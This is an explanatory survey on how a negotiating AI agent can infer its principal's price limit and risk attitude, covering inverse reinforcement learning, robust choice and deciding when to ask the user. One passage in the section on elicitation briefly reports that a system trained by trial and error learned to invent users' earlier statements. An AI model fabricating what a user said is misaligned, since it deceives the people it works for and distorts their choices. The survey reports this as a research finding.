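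How risk tolerant a person appears depends even more on the method of measurement than on the area of life. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking, some of them self-reports and others tasks such as choosing between lotteries, usually for real money. The average correlation between self-reports and tasks was 0.06, so one explains less than 1% of the variation in the other. The average correlation was 0.08 between different tasks and 0.20 between different self-reports. For comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the lowest acceptable correlation between measures of the same thing.

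Frey and colleagues did find a general willingness to take risks, which showed up in people's descriptions of themselves and in their reports of real habits such as smoking. It was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the scores of 109 participants who repeated the measures six months later. But it explained little or none of how people behaved in the tasks, and task scores had an average correlation of 0.46 over the same period.

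Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found much the same in data from 579,114 people. The average correlation across 358 measures was 0.17, and it was around 0.1 or lower between different types of measure, such as self-reports and tasks. They estimate that only about 25% of the differences between people's task scores reflect something other than random error, compared with 61% for self-reports of attitude. But differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, so random error doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree.

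Risk tolerance also changes with the stakes. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20 but didn't pay them out, people chose much as before. When they paid out the larger prizes, the share of people who chose the safe lottery more than four times rose from about two thirds to about four fifths. A principal who will gamble $6 may be careful with $600, and a question about an imaginary $600 might not reveal this.

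None of these studies followed people through repeated haggling over similar goods, so the principal's willingness to hold out for a cheaper bicycle could be more stable than these figures suggest. Still, an agent would be unwise to infer it from a taste for skydiving or risky investments. The principal's behavior in similar purchases at similar stakes is more relevant, though it also reflects their limit and their beliefs about each seller.

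### What caution costs a bargainer

In John Nash's bargaining model, a more risk-averse bargainer gets a smaller share. The model picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility over having no deal. If the bicycle buyer's limit is $60, the seller's is $50, and both are risk neutral, the price is $55. If the buyer is instead risk averse, with square-root utility, the price rises to $56.67 and the buyer's surplus falls from $5 to $3.33.

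The result has exceptions. Volij and Winter show that it depends on how the theory represents risk aversion. In a theory that separates people's attitude to risk from how they value money, Nash's division stays the same when either of two risk-averse bargainers becomes more risk averse. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, finds that when bargainers don't know each other's attitudes to risk, one side's greater risk aversion can leave the other worse off. A bargainer may want to seem more risk averse than they are.

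The effect appears in experiments but can be small. Three experiments in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1988) supported the standard prediction, but at the stakes used, risk aversion may have mattered less than focal points, which are agreements that stand out, such as an equal split. Dickinson also found only some evidence that risk-averse participants earned less.

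A cautious principal can reasonably accept a lower average surplus in return for certainty. For a buyer with a limit of $60, holding out for a 60% chance of buying at $54 is worth $3.60 on average, while accepting $57 is worth a certain $3. A principal with square-root utility would prefer the certain $3, so an agent that held out for them would be taking a risk they didn't want.

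## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring goals from conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number for how good each result is, and a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behavior and searches for a reward that would explain it. An agent does a very simple version of this when it concludes from a refused final offer of $66 that the limit was below $66. An IRL algorithm can use longer records and estimate several unknowns at once, such as the limit and how much the principal dislikes haggling.

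Economists have estimated preferences from choices in a similar way since the 1970s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that they have arrived at closely related formulas.

### Why not copy the principal?

A simpler approach is imitation, in which a program learns what the principal does in each situation and does the same. An agent that copied the bicycle buyer would open at $45, refuse $57 and settle at $54. If a new seller made a final offer of $57, the agent would refuse it, because the closest example is the buyer's earlier refusal of $57. A principal with a limit of $60 would then lose a surplus of $3. The buyer had refused $57 in the hope of a better price, but a final offer rules that out. An agent that had inferred a limit near $60 would accept.

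Copying someone's behavior works better when the new situation responds to actions as the old one did. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under a common model of choice, a good description of someone's behavior is enough to compare two courses of action in the same environment. That description is no longer sufficient if the environment starts to respond differently.

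Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied so little that economists can't tell from past sales what people would buy if it fell, so they estimated what car buyers want and simulated what they would choose under other taxes. The largest application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of improved the quality of Google Maps' recommended routes by 16–24%, but it estimated route preferences from 110 million trips, while the bicycle buyer's agent has only three records.

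### A negotiation as a decision problem

IRL algorithms usually describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making one choice after another under uncertainty. For the bicycle negotiations, it would have these parts:

- **States.** A state is where the talks stand: the seller's latest price, the principal's latest offer, and whether the seller has called the price final.
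- **Actions.** The principal can accept, offer another price or walk away.
- **Transition probabilities.** These are the chances of each response from the seller.
- **Reward.** Buying at price x is worth L − x, where L is the unknown limit, and no deal is worth 0. The model could also subtract a cost for each message, or add a bonus for the pleasure of beating the seller down.
- **Choice model.** This is an assumption about how the reward leads to actions. For example, the principal might always take the best action, or usually take it.

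The algorithm tries different values for the unknown numbers. For each set of values, it calculates Q(s, a) for every action available at each point in the record. Q(s, a) is the total reward the principal could expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. The choice model turns these figures into a probability for each move the principal made, and the algorithm looks for the values that make the record most probable.

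IRL still requires an estimate of how likely the principal thought the seller was to come down, because the value of holding out for $54 depends on it.

Setting "no deal" to 0 is also a choice. In the usual probabilistic models, adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state leaves behavior unchanged, so we can't infer the absolute level from behavior. Economists often set the level by giving the outside option a value of zero. That is harmless here, because a limit is already the value of the bicycle relative to the outside option.

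### Three versions of the search

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for a person who always acts optimally. In the simplest case, the observer knows what the person would do in every state. Call that action a₁. A reward R is then consistent with the behavior if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward in each state, P_a contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expression (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the total reward the person can expect from each state if they keep acting as they do. The inequality means that switching to another action for one step never leads to better states on average.

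For the bicycle records, assuming that the principal chose optimally gives the same interval as the bounding rules, $54 to $66. But the inequality also holds if every reward is zero, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore prefer rewards under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by a wide margin, though this preference is a tie-breaker and not evidence about the person. If it were applied to the $66 walk-away alone, it would favor the lowest limit the algorithm was allowed to consider, because the lower the limit, the more the principal saved by leaving.

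Real people are not perfectly consistent, and one careless choice could rule out their true reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that better courses of action are more probable. A whole sequence of actions ζ has the probability

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(ζ) lists features of the sequence, θ gives each feature a weight, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of the many distributions that would reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

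For someone buying a bicycle, the features could be whether there was a deal (1 or 0) and the price paid. If their weights were 18 and −0.3, the most the principal would pay is 18/0.3 = $60, where the value of a purchase falls to zero. The algorithm finds the weights by comparing the demonstrations with its own predictions. If the principal makes fewer deals than the current weights predict, the algorithm lowers the weight on making a deal. It keeps adjusting the weights until the average of each feature in its predictions matches the average in the demonstrations.

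Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips kept out of training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for a prediction based on travel time. The method is less suited to haggling than to driving. When actions have uncertain results, it relies on an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behavior, but a buyer who holds out for $54 is gambling.

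Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability for every possible reward instead of looking for one answer. They start with a prior, which says how likely each reward seemed before any evidence, and assume that the person takes action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′, R))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Multiplying the prior by the probability of each recorded action, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the updated probabilities. The number α is the consistency parameter. At 0, the person chooses at random, and as α grows, they almost always take the best action.

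Ng and Russell's method is a special case. When the behavior is optimal and fully known, the method returns the single most probable reward under a prior that favors rewards near zero.

### How much one walk-away shows

When the seller made a final offer of $66, the principal could buy, for a surplus of L − 66, or leave, for 0. Writing b for the consistency parameter, the formula above becomes

P(walk away | L) = 1 / (1 + exp(b(L − 66)))

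The table gives this probability for two values of b.

| Limit | Chance of walking away if b = 1.5 | Chance of walking away if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $54 | nearly 100% | 97% |
| $60 | nearly 100% | 86% |
| $63 | 99% | 71% |
| $66 | 50% | 50% |
| $69 | 1% | 29% |
| $72 | 0.01% | 14% |

If the agent initially considers limits of $60 and $69 equally likely, then after the walk-away it would consider $69 about 1% as likely as $60 with b = 1.5, but about 34% as likely with b = 0.3. The difference comes entirely from how consistent the agent assumes the principal is. With b = 0.3, the agent would need about four such walk-aways to rule out $69 as firmly as it would after one with b = 1.5.

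The formula describes someone whose limit varies randomly from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of about $1.20 if b = 1.5 and $6 if b = 0.3. Economists tend to attribute this variation to circumstances the observer can't see, such as the weather or a broken bus, while IRL researchers often treat it as error. The formula is the same under both interpretations, but an agent should respect a change in circumstances and might want to correct an error.

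How much b matters depends on what the agent does with the result. If every whole-dollar limit from $54 to $78 seems equally likely at first, then after the walk-away the average of the remaining limits is about $59.80 with b = 1.5 and $61 with b = 0.3. But the chance that the limit is above $66 is 2% in the first case and 16% in the second. Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent trying to minimize its expected loss can act on the average reward, so the choice of b would hardly affect that agent. It would matter a great deal to an agent deciding whether it is safe to rule out prices above $66.

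The agent can't estimate b from the bicycle records. The principal bought at $54 and left at $66, as a perfectly consistent buyer with any limit between those prices would have done, so the best-fitting b is infinitely large. Two decisions are too few to show how inconsistent someone is. The agent could use a value estimated from other buyers, but the principal may be more or less consistent than they are.

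### When the choice model is wrong

The formula treats departures from the best choice as random, so their effects should even out over many records. But people often repeat the same mistake. For example, a principal with a limit of $70 might walk away from every first "final" offer because sellers sometimes call back. After five such walk-aways at $66, the formula with b = 0.3 would make a $70 limit about 700 times less likely than a $60 limit, and more records like these would make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

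*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming a person is rational can lead to worse inferences about their rewards than ignoring their behavior and keeping the prior. Irrational behavior can also reveal more than rational behavior if the observer models it correctly. For example, a buyer who habitually opens at three quarters of their limit reveals a limit of $60 by offering $45, while a more careful bargainer wouldn't give theirs away. But the agent would have to know about the habit, which one opening offer can't show.

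A good fit doesn't prove that the choice model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the maximum-entropy model can explain any behavior in which every action has some chance of happening. The model will therefore produce a reward even for a person who doesn't choose the way it assumes, and that reward may be wrong.

### Goals or mistakes?

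Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't separate a person's goals from their biases using behavior alone. They divide a person into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. Even if the observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward would fit, because some planner would turn it into that behavior.

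All of these explanations fit the bicycle buyer:

- They have a limit of $60 and bargain competently.
- They want nothing at all and act by reflex.
- They want to make exactly the moves they made, so refusing $57 was a goal in itself.
- They want the reverse of what a bargain hunter wants, and always choose the action that serves their goals worst.

An agent that believed the last explanation would try to get its principal the worst deals it could.

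Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. By this measure, the reflex explanation is very simple, since it needs little more than a description of the behavior. The explanation in which each move is its own goal is also very simple. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, because it only adds a minus sign to the goals and another to the planner.

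They also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. It also depends on judgments about what counts as rational, which differ between cultures and can change with how the same person is asked.

Critics of this informal step argue that the true goals and biases might be the shortest way to generate human behavior. A description of them would certainly be long, but so would any program that reproduced the behavior, which comes from a complicated brain. The laws of physics are likewise complicated and still the simplest account of what physicists observe. This is a fair objection, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their claim a conjecture. But the objection gives no reason to reject the reversed explanation, which is about as simple as the true one, however long both are.

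Even if the two explanations predict the same behavior, it matters which one an agent believes when it acts for the principal, because they call for opposite actions. It wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to predict the principal. A follow-up blog post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts preferences with theories in physics, where it accepts that the choice between theories with the same predictions doesn't matter.

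People infer each other's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, which people didn't get from observation alone. A negotiating agent can have such assumptions too. It can safely assume that buyers would rather pay less and don't systematically do the opposite of what they want, which rules out the absurd explanations. But these assumptions don't distinguish a calm principal with a limit of $60 from one with a limit of $70 who left in anger, and this milder ambiguity is the real problem for a bargaining agent.

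### Learning risk attitude separately

Most IRL methods assume people are risk neutral, so they attribute caution to something else, such as a higher price limit. If a cautious principal with a limit of $60 agreed to pay $57 rather than take a 60% chance of a deal at $54, the algorithm would infer a limit of at least $61.50.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, represent risk attitude with a separate utility function, U. In their model, the person chooses the plan with the highest expected value of U(total reward). Lazzati and Metelli take the reward as known and try to learn U.

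For the bicycle buyer, this means the agent must already know the limit. Even if it also knew that the principal saw a 60% chance of getting a price of $54, it could infer from the refusal of $57 only that U(3) is at most 60% of U(6). The principal could still be risk neutral, mildly risk averse or risk seeking to any degree. The agent would also learn nothing about U(1) or U(5), which would matter with another seller.

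Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities can perfectly explain the behavior in one environment yet have no best plan in common once the rewards or probabilities change. Even without such a change, imitation is risky because a plan that is almost ideal under one utility can be much worse under another that fits the behavior equally well.

Observing choices in several environments shrinks the set of possible utilities, because the true utility has to fit them all. If the principal also accepted $57 when the chance of $54 was only 40%, then U(3) would be between 40% and 60% of U(6). Someone who knew the best plans in every possible environment could identify the utility exactly (given at least three states, two actions and two steps). An agent that has seen only a few negotiations will know far less. It would also have to learn the limit together with the utility, which Lazzati and Metelli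 describe as a harder problem and leave open.

In one study, researchers asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step game with money as the reward. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already won, which earlier IRL models don't allow for. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible in haggling too. A principal who has just saved $100 on a sofa might take more risks when bargaining for a bicycle.

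The reward for the same action may also vary. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) infer a probability distribution over possible rewards for an action, and compare whole distributions of results instead of averages. This would suit a principal with no settled limit, although estimating a distribution takes more evidence than estimating one number.

### Keeping every limit that fits

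Most algorithms pick one reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set and choose the action x whose worst possible loss is smallest:

minimize over x: the maximum of Loss(R, x) over all R in the feasible set

The bicycle buyer's limit is between $54 and $66. If a new seller makes a final offer, the agent can compare the most it could lose by accepting with the most it could lose by refusing.

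| Final offer | Worst loss if the agent accepts | Worst loss if it refuses | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56 | $2 | $10 | Accept |
| $60 | $6 | $6 | Either |
| $64 | $10 | $2 | Refuse |

The agent should therefore accept offers below $60 and refuse offers above it. It can use this cutoff without assuming that the limit is $60, since any limit in the interval could still be the true one. If the principal minds overpaying by a dollar twice as much as missing a dollar of surplus, the cutoff falls to $58.

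The loss that remains after the safest choice measures how little the evidence helps with that decision. It is $2 for an offer of $56 and $6 for an offer of $60, so the agent has more reason to check with the principal about the $60 offer.

This approach needs a ceiling on the limit, which the walk-away at $66 provides. Without it, refusing could mean an unlimited loss, so the agent would accept any price. The worst case is a useful guide only if the set of possible limits excludes implausible ones.

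The feasible set is also sensitive to small mistakes because it has a sharp boundary, which includes a limit of $65.99 but excludes one of $66.01. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) replaces this boundary with a sliding scale. It scores each reward by how much the person would have lost by behaving as they did if that reward were the true one. Walking away from $66 would have cost a principal $1 if their limit were $67 and $14 if it were $80, so the $67 limit is much more compatible with the evidence.

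*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of score to allow for imperfect people. The user states the most that each demonstrator's behavior could lose them, and the method keeps every reward consistent with those bounds. If each of the bicycle buyer's decisions cost them at most $3, their limit is between $51 and $69. A bound in dollars is easier to discuss with a principal than a consistency parameter, but it is still an assumption. If the principal stormed out at $66 when their limit was $72, the interval would exclude their actual limit.

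When the bounds are right, the true reward stays in the set, and new demonstrations can only narrow the set. Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy estimates have no such guarantee. They construct cases where their own method's possible error can be made as small as they like while the maximum-entropy estimate remains wrong by a fixed amount. Maximum-entropy estimates tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often, even when it isn't the best choice. A principal who usually gives in because they are tired of messaging could therefore lead an agent to assign too high a reward to giving in.

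### When the seller adapts

A seller watches the buyer and adjusts, but these methods treat the seller as part of the environment, with a fixed probability of making each response. The principal insisted on $54 partly to change what price the seller thought they could get.

Ignoring this can distort the inferred limit. Suppose sellers in general come down to $54 about 60% of the time, but the principal is persuasive enough to get that price 75% of the time, and knows it. If the principal is risk neutral, an agent using the 60% figure would conclude from the refusal of $57 that the limit was below $61.50. Using the correct 75%, it would conclude only that the limit was below $66.

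Ramachandran and Amir also assume that a person's way of choosing doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Negotiators break this assumption whenever they respond to the other side's concessions. The model can include the history of offers in the state, but then states rarely repeat, and a handful of records will cover very few of them.

Another approach is to model both sides as players in a game. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, combine the maximum-entropy principle with regret, which is how much a player could have gained by acting differently. Their method predicts how players behave and can recover a reward. An agent using it to haggle would still need evidence about sellers as well as its principal, and a seller's limit is as hard to observe as the principal's.

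The seller may also be studying the buyer, with software like Restificar and Haddawy's. An agent that always made the best move given its principal's limit could reveal that limit to such a seller. The agent would have to conceal the limit while still negotiating well within it, which would make its negotiations harder to interpret as demonstrations later.

Final offers largely avoid these difficulties, because the seller has no next move for the principal to influence or predict.

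## Asking the principal: which questions are worth the interruption

The agent can tell from the bicycle buyer's records only that their limit is between $54 and $66. If the agent asked, the principal might settle the matter in one sentence. Researchers call learning preferences this way elicitation. But each question takes up the principal's time, and the seller may sell the bicycle to someone else while the agent waits. An agent that checked every message with its principal would hardly save them any work, so it needs to work out which answers would improve its decisions enough to justify the interruption.

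### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the agent can expect to do by asking than by deciding alone:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (best expected result given that answer) − (best expected result without asking)

Suppose the agent thinks the principal's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $54 to $66, and a seller makes a final offer of $60. The average limit is also $60, so buying without asking brings an average surplus of zero, the same as refusing. If the agent asks whether the principal would pay $60, the principal has a 50% chance of saying yes. The limit is then between $60 and $66, so buying brings an average surplus of $3. If the principal says no, the agent refuses the offer and loses nothing. Asking is therefore worth half of $3, or $1.50.

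| Final offer | Best choice without asking | Average surplus without asking | Average surplus after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | Accept | $5.00 | $5.04 | $0.04 |
| $58 | Accept | $2.00 | $2.67 | $0.67 |
| $60 | Either | $0 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $62 | Refuse | $0 | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| $65 | Refuse | $0 | $0.04 | $0.04 |

Asking the principal helps most when accepting and rejecting an offer look about equally good. At $55, asking helps only if the principal's limit is below $55. The chance of that is 1 in 12, and not asking would then cost the principal 50 cents on average. If an interruption bothers the principal as much as losing $1, the agent should ask about final offers between about $58.90 and $61.10 and decide on the rest itself.

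The most informative question about the limit isn't always the most valuable. Asking "Is your limit above $60?" halves the interval, which is the most a yes-or-no question is guaranteed to do. But if the final offer is $64, the answer is worth nothing, because the agent would refuse after a no and also after a yes, when the average limit is still only $63. Asking whether the limit is above $64 is worth about 17 cents.

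Before the talks start, the agent doesn't know what the final offer will be. If every offer from $54 to $66 is equally likely, knowing the exact limit in advance is worth 50 cents on average. If the same limit will apply to ten such offers, asking about it once is worth $5.

### Algorithms that decide when to ask

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a puzzle about a character called Pandora, who has several closed boxes with unknown prizes. She pays to open each box and can keep only one prize. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, apply his solution to a negotiating agent. Each possible deal is a box, and opening it means asking the user what the deal is worth to them. The algorithm gives each deal an index z, which solves

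∫ (x − z) dF(x) = c, integrating over all values x above z

Here F is the probability distribution of the deal's value, and c is the cost of asking. The left side is the average amount by which the deal would improve on one already worth z. The agent asks about the deal with the highest index, and stops when no remaining index is higher than the value of the best deal it knows.

Suppose two bicycles are for sale at fixed prices and each question costs $1. Buying the first would leave the principal between $0 and $20 better off, and buying the second between $8 and $12. The average is $10 for both, but the first has an index of about $13.68 and the second about $9.17. The agent should ask about the first and buy it if the principal values the deal at $9.17 or more. Otherwise it should ask about the second. The agent starts with the more uncertain bicycle because that one might be a bargain,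 and if it isn't, the agent has lost only $1.

The full algorithm also allows for the chance that the other side will reject a deal. Baarslag and Gerding tested it in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. Over most of the range of question costs, it did significantly better than simpler rules, such as asking about everything or about the deals with the highest expected value.

The method has two drawbacks for haggling over a price. The agent can offer or accept only deals it has asked about, so it would have to check a $55 offer even though the answer is worth only 4 cents. The method also treats the values of different deals as unrelated, even though a principal who would pay $60 for a bicycle would also pay $57.

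*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) allows less demanding questions, such as whether a deal is worth more than some amount. The agent plans a sequence of offers, starting with the one its user probably likes best. For each available question, it works out the best plan after every possible answer and how well that plan would do on average. It then subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's gain and asks the question with the largest result, or none if no result is positive.

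In their example, an agent sells a household's stored energy to a neighbor. On a scale from 0 to 1, one deal has a known value and the other is worth between 0.5 and 1. The agent plans to offer the uncertain deal first, but it could ask whether that deal is worth more than 0.75. If the answer is no, that deal's average value would be 0.625. If the known deal is worth 0.6, the agent would offer the uncertain deal first after either answer, so the question is worth nothing. If the known deal is worth 0.7, a no would lead the agent to offer the known deal first. But if the neighbor has a 50% chance of accepting each deal, the question is still worth only about 0.009, because the agent will offer the other deal anyway if the neighbor rejects the first.

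Baarslag and Kaisers compared their agent with others that always asked the question closest to an even split between yes and no. Their agent did better at every question cost they tried, in three scenarios from a negotiation competition. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as each question cost less than 6% of the value of the best possible deal.

Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, let the agent choose any cutoff for the question "Is this deal worth more than x?", whereas their earlier method picked from a fixed list. They prove that a question is worth nothing if neither answer would change the deal's place in the agent's plan. In ten competition scenarios, the new method did slightly better than the earlier one, and both did better than the Pandora method. In a separate test on random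 scenarios, however, both were over a thousand times slower than Pandora.

Their method assumes that the other side never walks away. Suppose the bicycle seller's final offer is $58 and there is a 25% chance that the seller leaves while the buyer's agent waits for an answer. The average surplus after asking then falls from $2.67 to $2, the same as accepting at once, so the agent gains nothing by asking. An agent can reduce this risk by asking early. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes the 2020 league, in which agents lost points for each question to their user but could ask and negotiate at the same time.

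These experiments used simulated users who always answered truthfully, and the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question. A real agent would have to estimate how disruptive a question would be, and the same question could be far more disruptive during a meeting than on a free evening.

### Interviews by language models

The algorithms above need someone to list the possible deals and settle the form of the questions in advance. A language model can write its own questions and interpret answers in ordinary language. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to interview people for five minutes and then predict their judgments. They tested this method, called GATE, on three topics: which articles people would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 generated open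 questions, yes-or-no questions, or examples for people to judge.

The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a paragraph of instructions instead of being interviewed. The interviews led to better predictions than the written instructions in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, though the sample was too small to be sure of this for the bread question. Participants generally found the interviews less demanding than writing. But five minutes may not be enough for a harder task. In Project Swap, agents that had chatted with their principals for about that long still ranked books poorly.

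*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the work between GPT-4 and a statistical model. In its system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to the user, such as whether an article is about science. The statistical model estimates how much the user cares about each one and picks the comparison that would reduce its uncertainty most on average (the highest expected information gain). GPT-4 then puts that comparison into words. About 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose one news article from each of 15 pairs. Given the same questions and answers, the statistical model predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did.

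Newer results also support keeping the calculation separate from the language model. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to guess what a new user would pay for things such as saving an hour of travel. A statistical model starts from these guesses and revises them as the user makes choices. Across seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, the guesses made the first predictions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than they were when the model started with no information. Leaving the predictions to the language model was never significantly better and was up to 18 points worse.

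The language model was badly overconfident, however. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range instead of a single number, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold to make them useful. At that rate, a $3 range for a bicycle buyer's limit would become $48. Overconfidence is especially harmful here because it also stops an agent from asking. An agent confident that the limit was between $61 and $63 would have no reason to check a final offer of $60. If the true limit was $56, it would overspend by $4.

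An agent can also ask fewer questions by drawing on other people's preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first learns which preferences tend to go together, so that an answer about one also informs its guesses about others. After five questions, its responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system that learned what to ask by trial and error. Most of the gain came from knowing these patterns, while adapting the questions to earlier answers saved about one question per conversation. A negotiating agent might learn that buyers who would pay more for delivery also tend to have higher limits, but it would need records from many other buyers.

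*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) presents a method that learns which tutoring style a student prefers from 24 choices between pairs of answers. The method cut the avoidable loss from showing random pairs by 44–48%, again with simulated students. *VISTA* (2026) stops asking when the most informative question left would add little compared with the best one at the start, rather than after a fixed number of questions. None of these studies measured how well a few questions reveal a price limit.

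Asking can also backfire. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to draw out preferences made their responses fit the user worse than a generic response would have. In one of their own experiments, the system trained by trial and error learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user went along with it. A busy principal might also go along with a false claim such as "You mentioned $65 was fine."

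### Whether to trust the answers

People can be wrong about their own preferences. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the features of articles by importance, and the rankings predicted their choices poorly. A principal who states a limit may likewise choose differently when a seller names a price.

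The way an agent asks can change the answer. Anchoring is the tendency for a number someone has just seen to pull their estimate towards it. In an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, students said whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Students with high digits named much higher prices. A bicycle buyer who has just read a seller's demand for $80 might therefore name a higher limit than they would have before reading it. The agent can avoid that anchor by asking before any seller has named a price, but asking "Would you pay $60?" introduces another.

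People also tend to demand more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to some students and found that the owners typically wanted about twice as much to sell a mug as other students would pay for one. An agent therefore shouldn't use the lowest price at which its principal would sell their old bicycle as the limit for buying a similar one. Even when the principal is buying, asking "How much would you pay to avoid losing this bicycle?" may get a higher answer than "How much would you pay for it?"

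Someone who has never thought about their limit may form one during the interview. Li and colleagues looked for signs that being interviewed changed people's preferences by comparing the judgments of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written their own instructions, and found no overall difference. But changes in opposite directions could have canceled out, and none of the topics involved prices. A change may also be an improvement. If the agent asks what the bus costs and the principal realizes that a bicycle would save them more than they thought, their new limit is probably a better guide than the old one.

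The most likely error in haggling is for the principal to name a target when the agent asks for a limit. They may say $54 because they paid that last time, or because they expect the agent to spend as much as it is allowed to. A more concrete question might prevent this: "If the seller's final price were $58 and you would otherwise take the bus, should I buy it?" If the principal says yes, the agent can ask about $60. It should ask separately what price they hope for.

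### A procedure that rewards honesty

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that gives people a reason to state their limits truthfully. A buyer states the most they would pay, and then someone draws a price at random. If the price is at or below the stated amount, the buyer must buy at that price. If it is higher, there is no sale. The stated amount affects whether the buyer gets the item, but not what they pay for it.

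Suppose the bicycle buyer's true limit is $60, and the price is equally likely to be anything from $50 to $70. If they say $54, they miss the bicycle at prices between $54 and $60, which they would gladly have paid. This has a 30% chance of happening and loses them $3 of surplus on average when it does, so the expected cost of understating is 90 cents. If they say $66, they may have to buy at a price between $60 and $66, which also has an expected cost of 90 cents. Saying $60 gets them the bicycle at every price they would accept and at no others. No other answer does better at any price, so honesty is best whatever their attitude to risk.

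The reward for precision is small, though, since misstating the limit by $1 costs only 2.5 cents on average in this example. The procedure also can't give people a limit they don't have. Ariely and colleagues used it in their experiment, and the arbitrary digits still affected the prices students named.

A negotiating agent usually can't draw the price at random, because the seller has to agree to it. But the principal still has a reason to be honest if the agent uses the stated limit only to decide which final offers to refuse. If the agent also uses it to decide how much to offer, the principal can gain by understating it. Suppose the seller's limit is $50 and the agent always settles halfway between the two limits. A principal whose true limit is $60 pays $55 after reporting it honestly, but $53 after claiming it is $56. The language-model buyers that gave in more readily when they had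 a high budget would create the same temptation. To get an honest limit, an agent should therefore base its opening offer and concessions on the target and what it knows about the seller, and explain this to the principal.

### The case for requiring a limit

Because old records reveal so little, a designer could require the principal to enter a limit before the agent negotiates. A buyer who enters $60 tells the agent more about their limit than the three demonstrations did. The agent can then decide on any final offer for that bicycle without interrupting them. Ordinary software can also enforce the limit by blocking any purchase above $60, whatever the language model writes. If something goes wrong, it is clear whether the principal chose the wrong number or the agent ignored it. Asking in advance also avoids the changes in bargaining that Pan and colleagues found when agents could consult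 a user during the talks.

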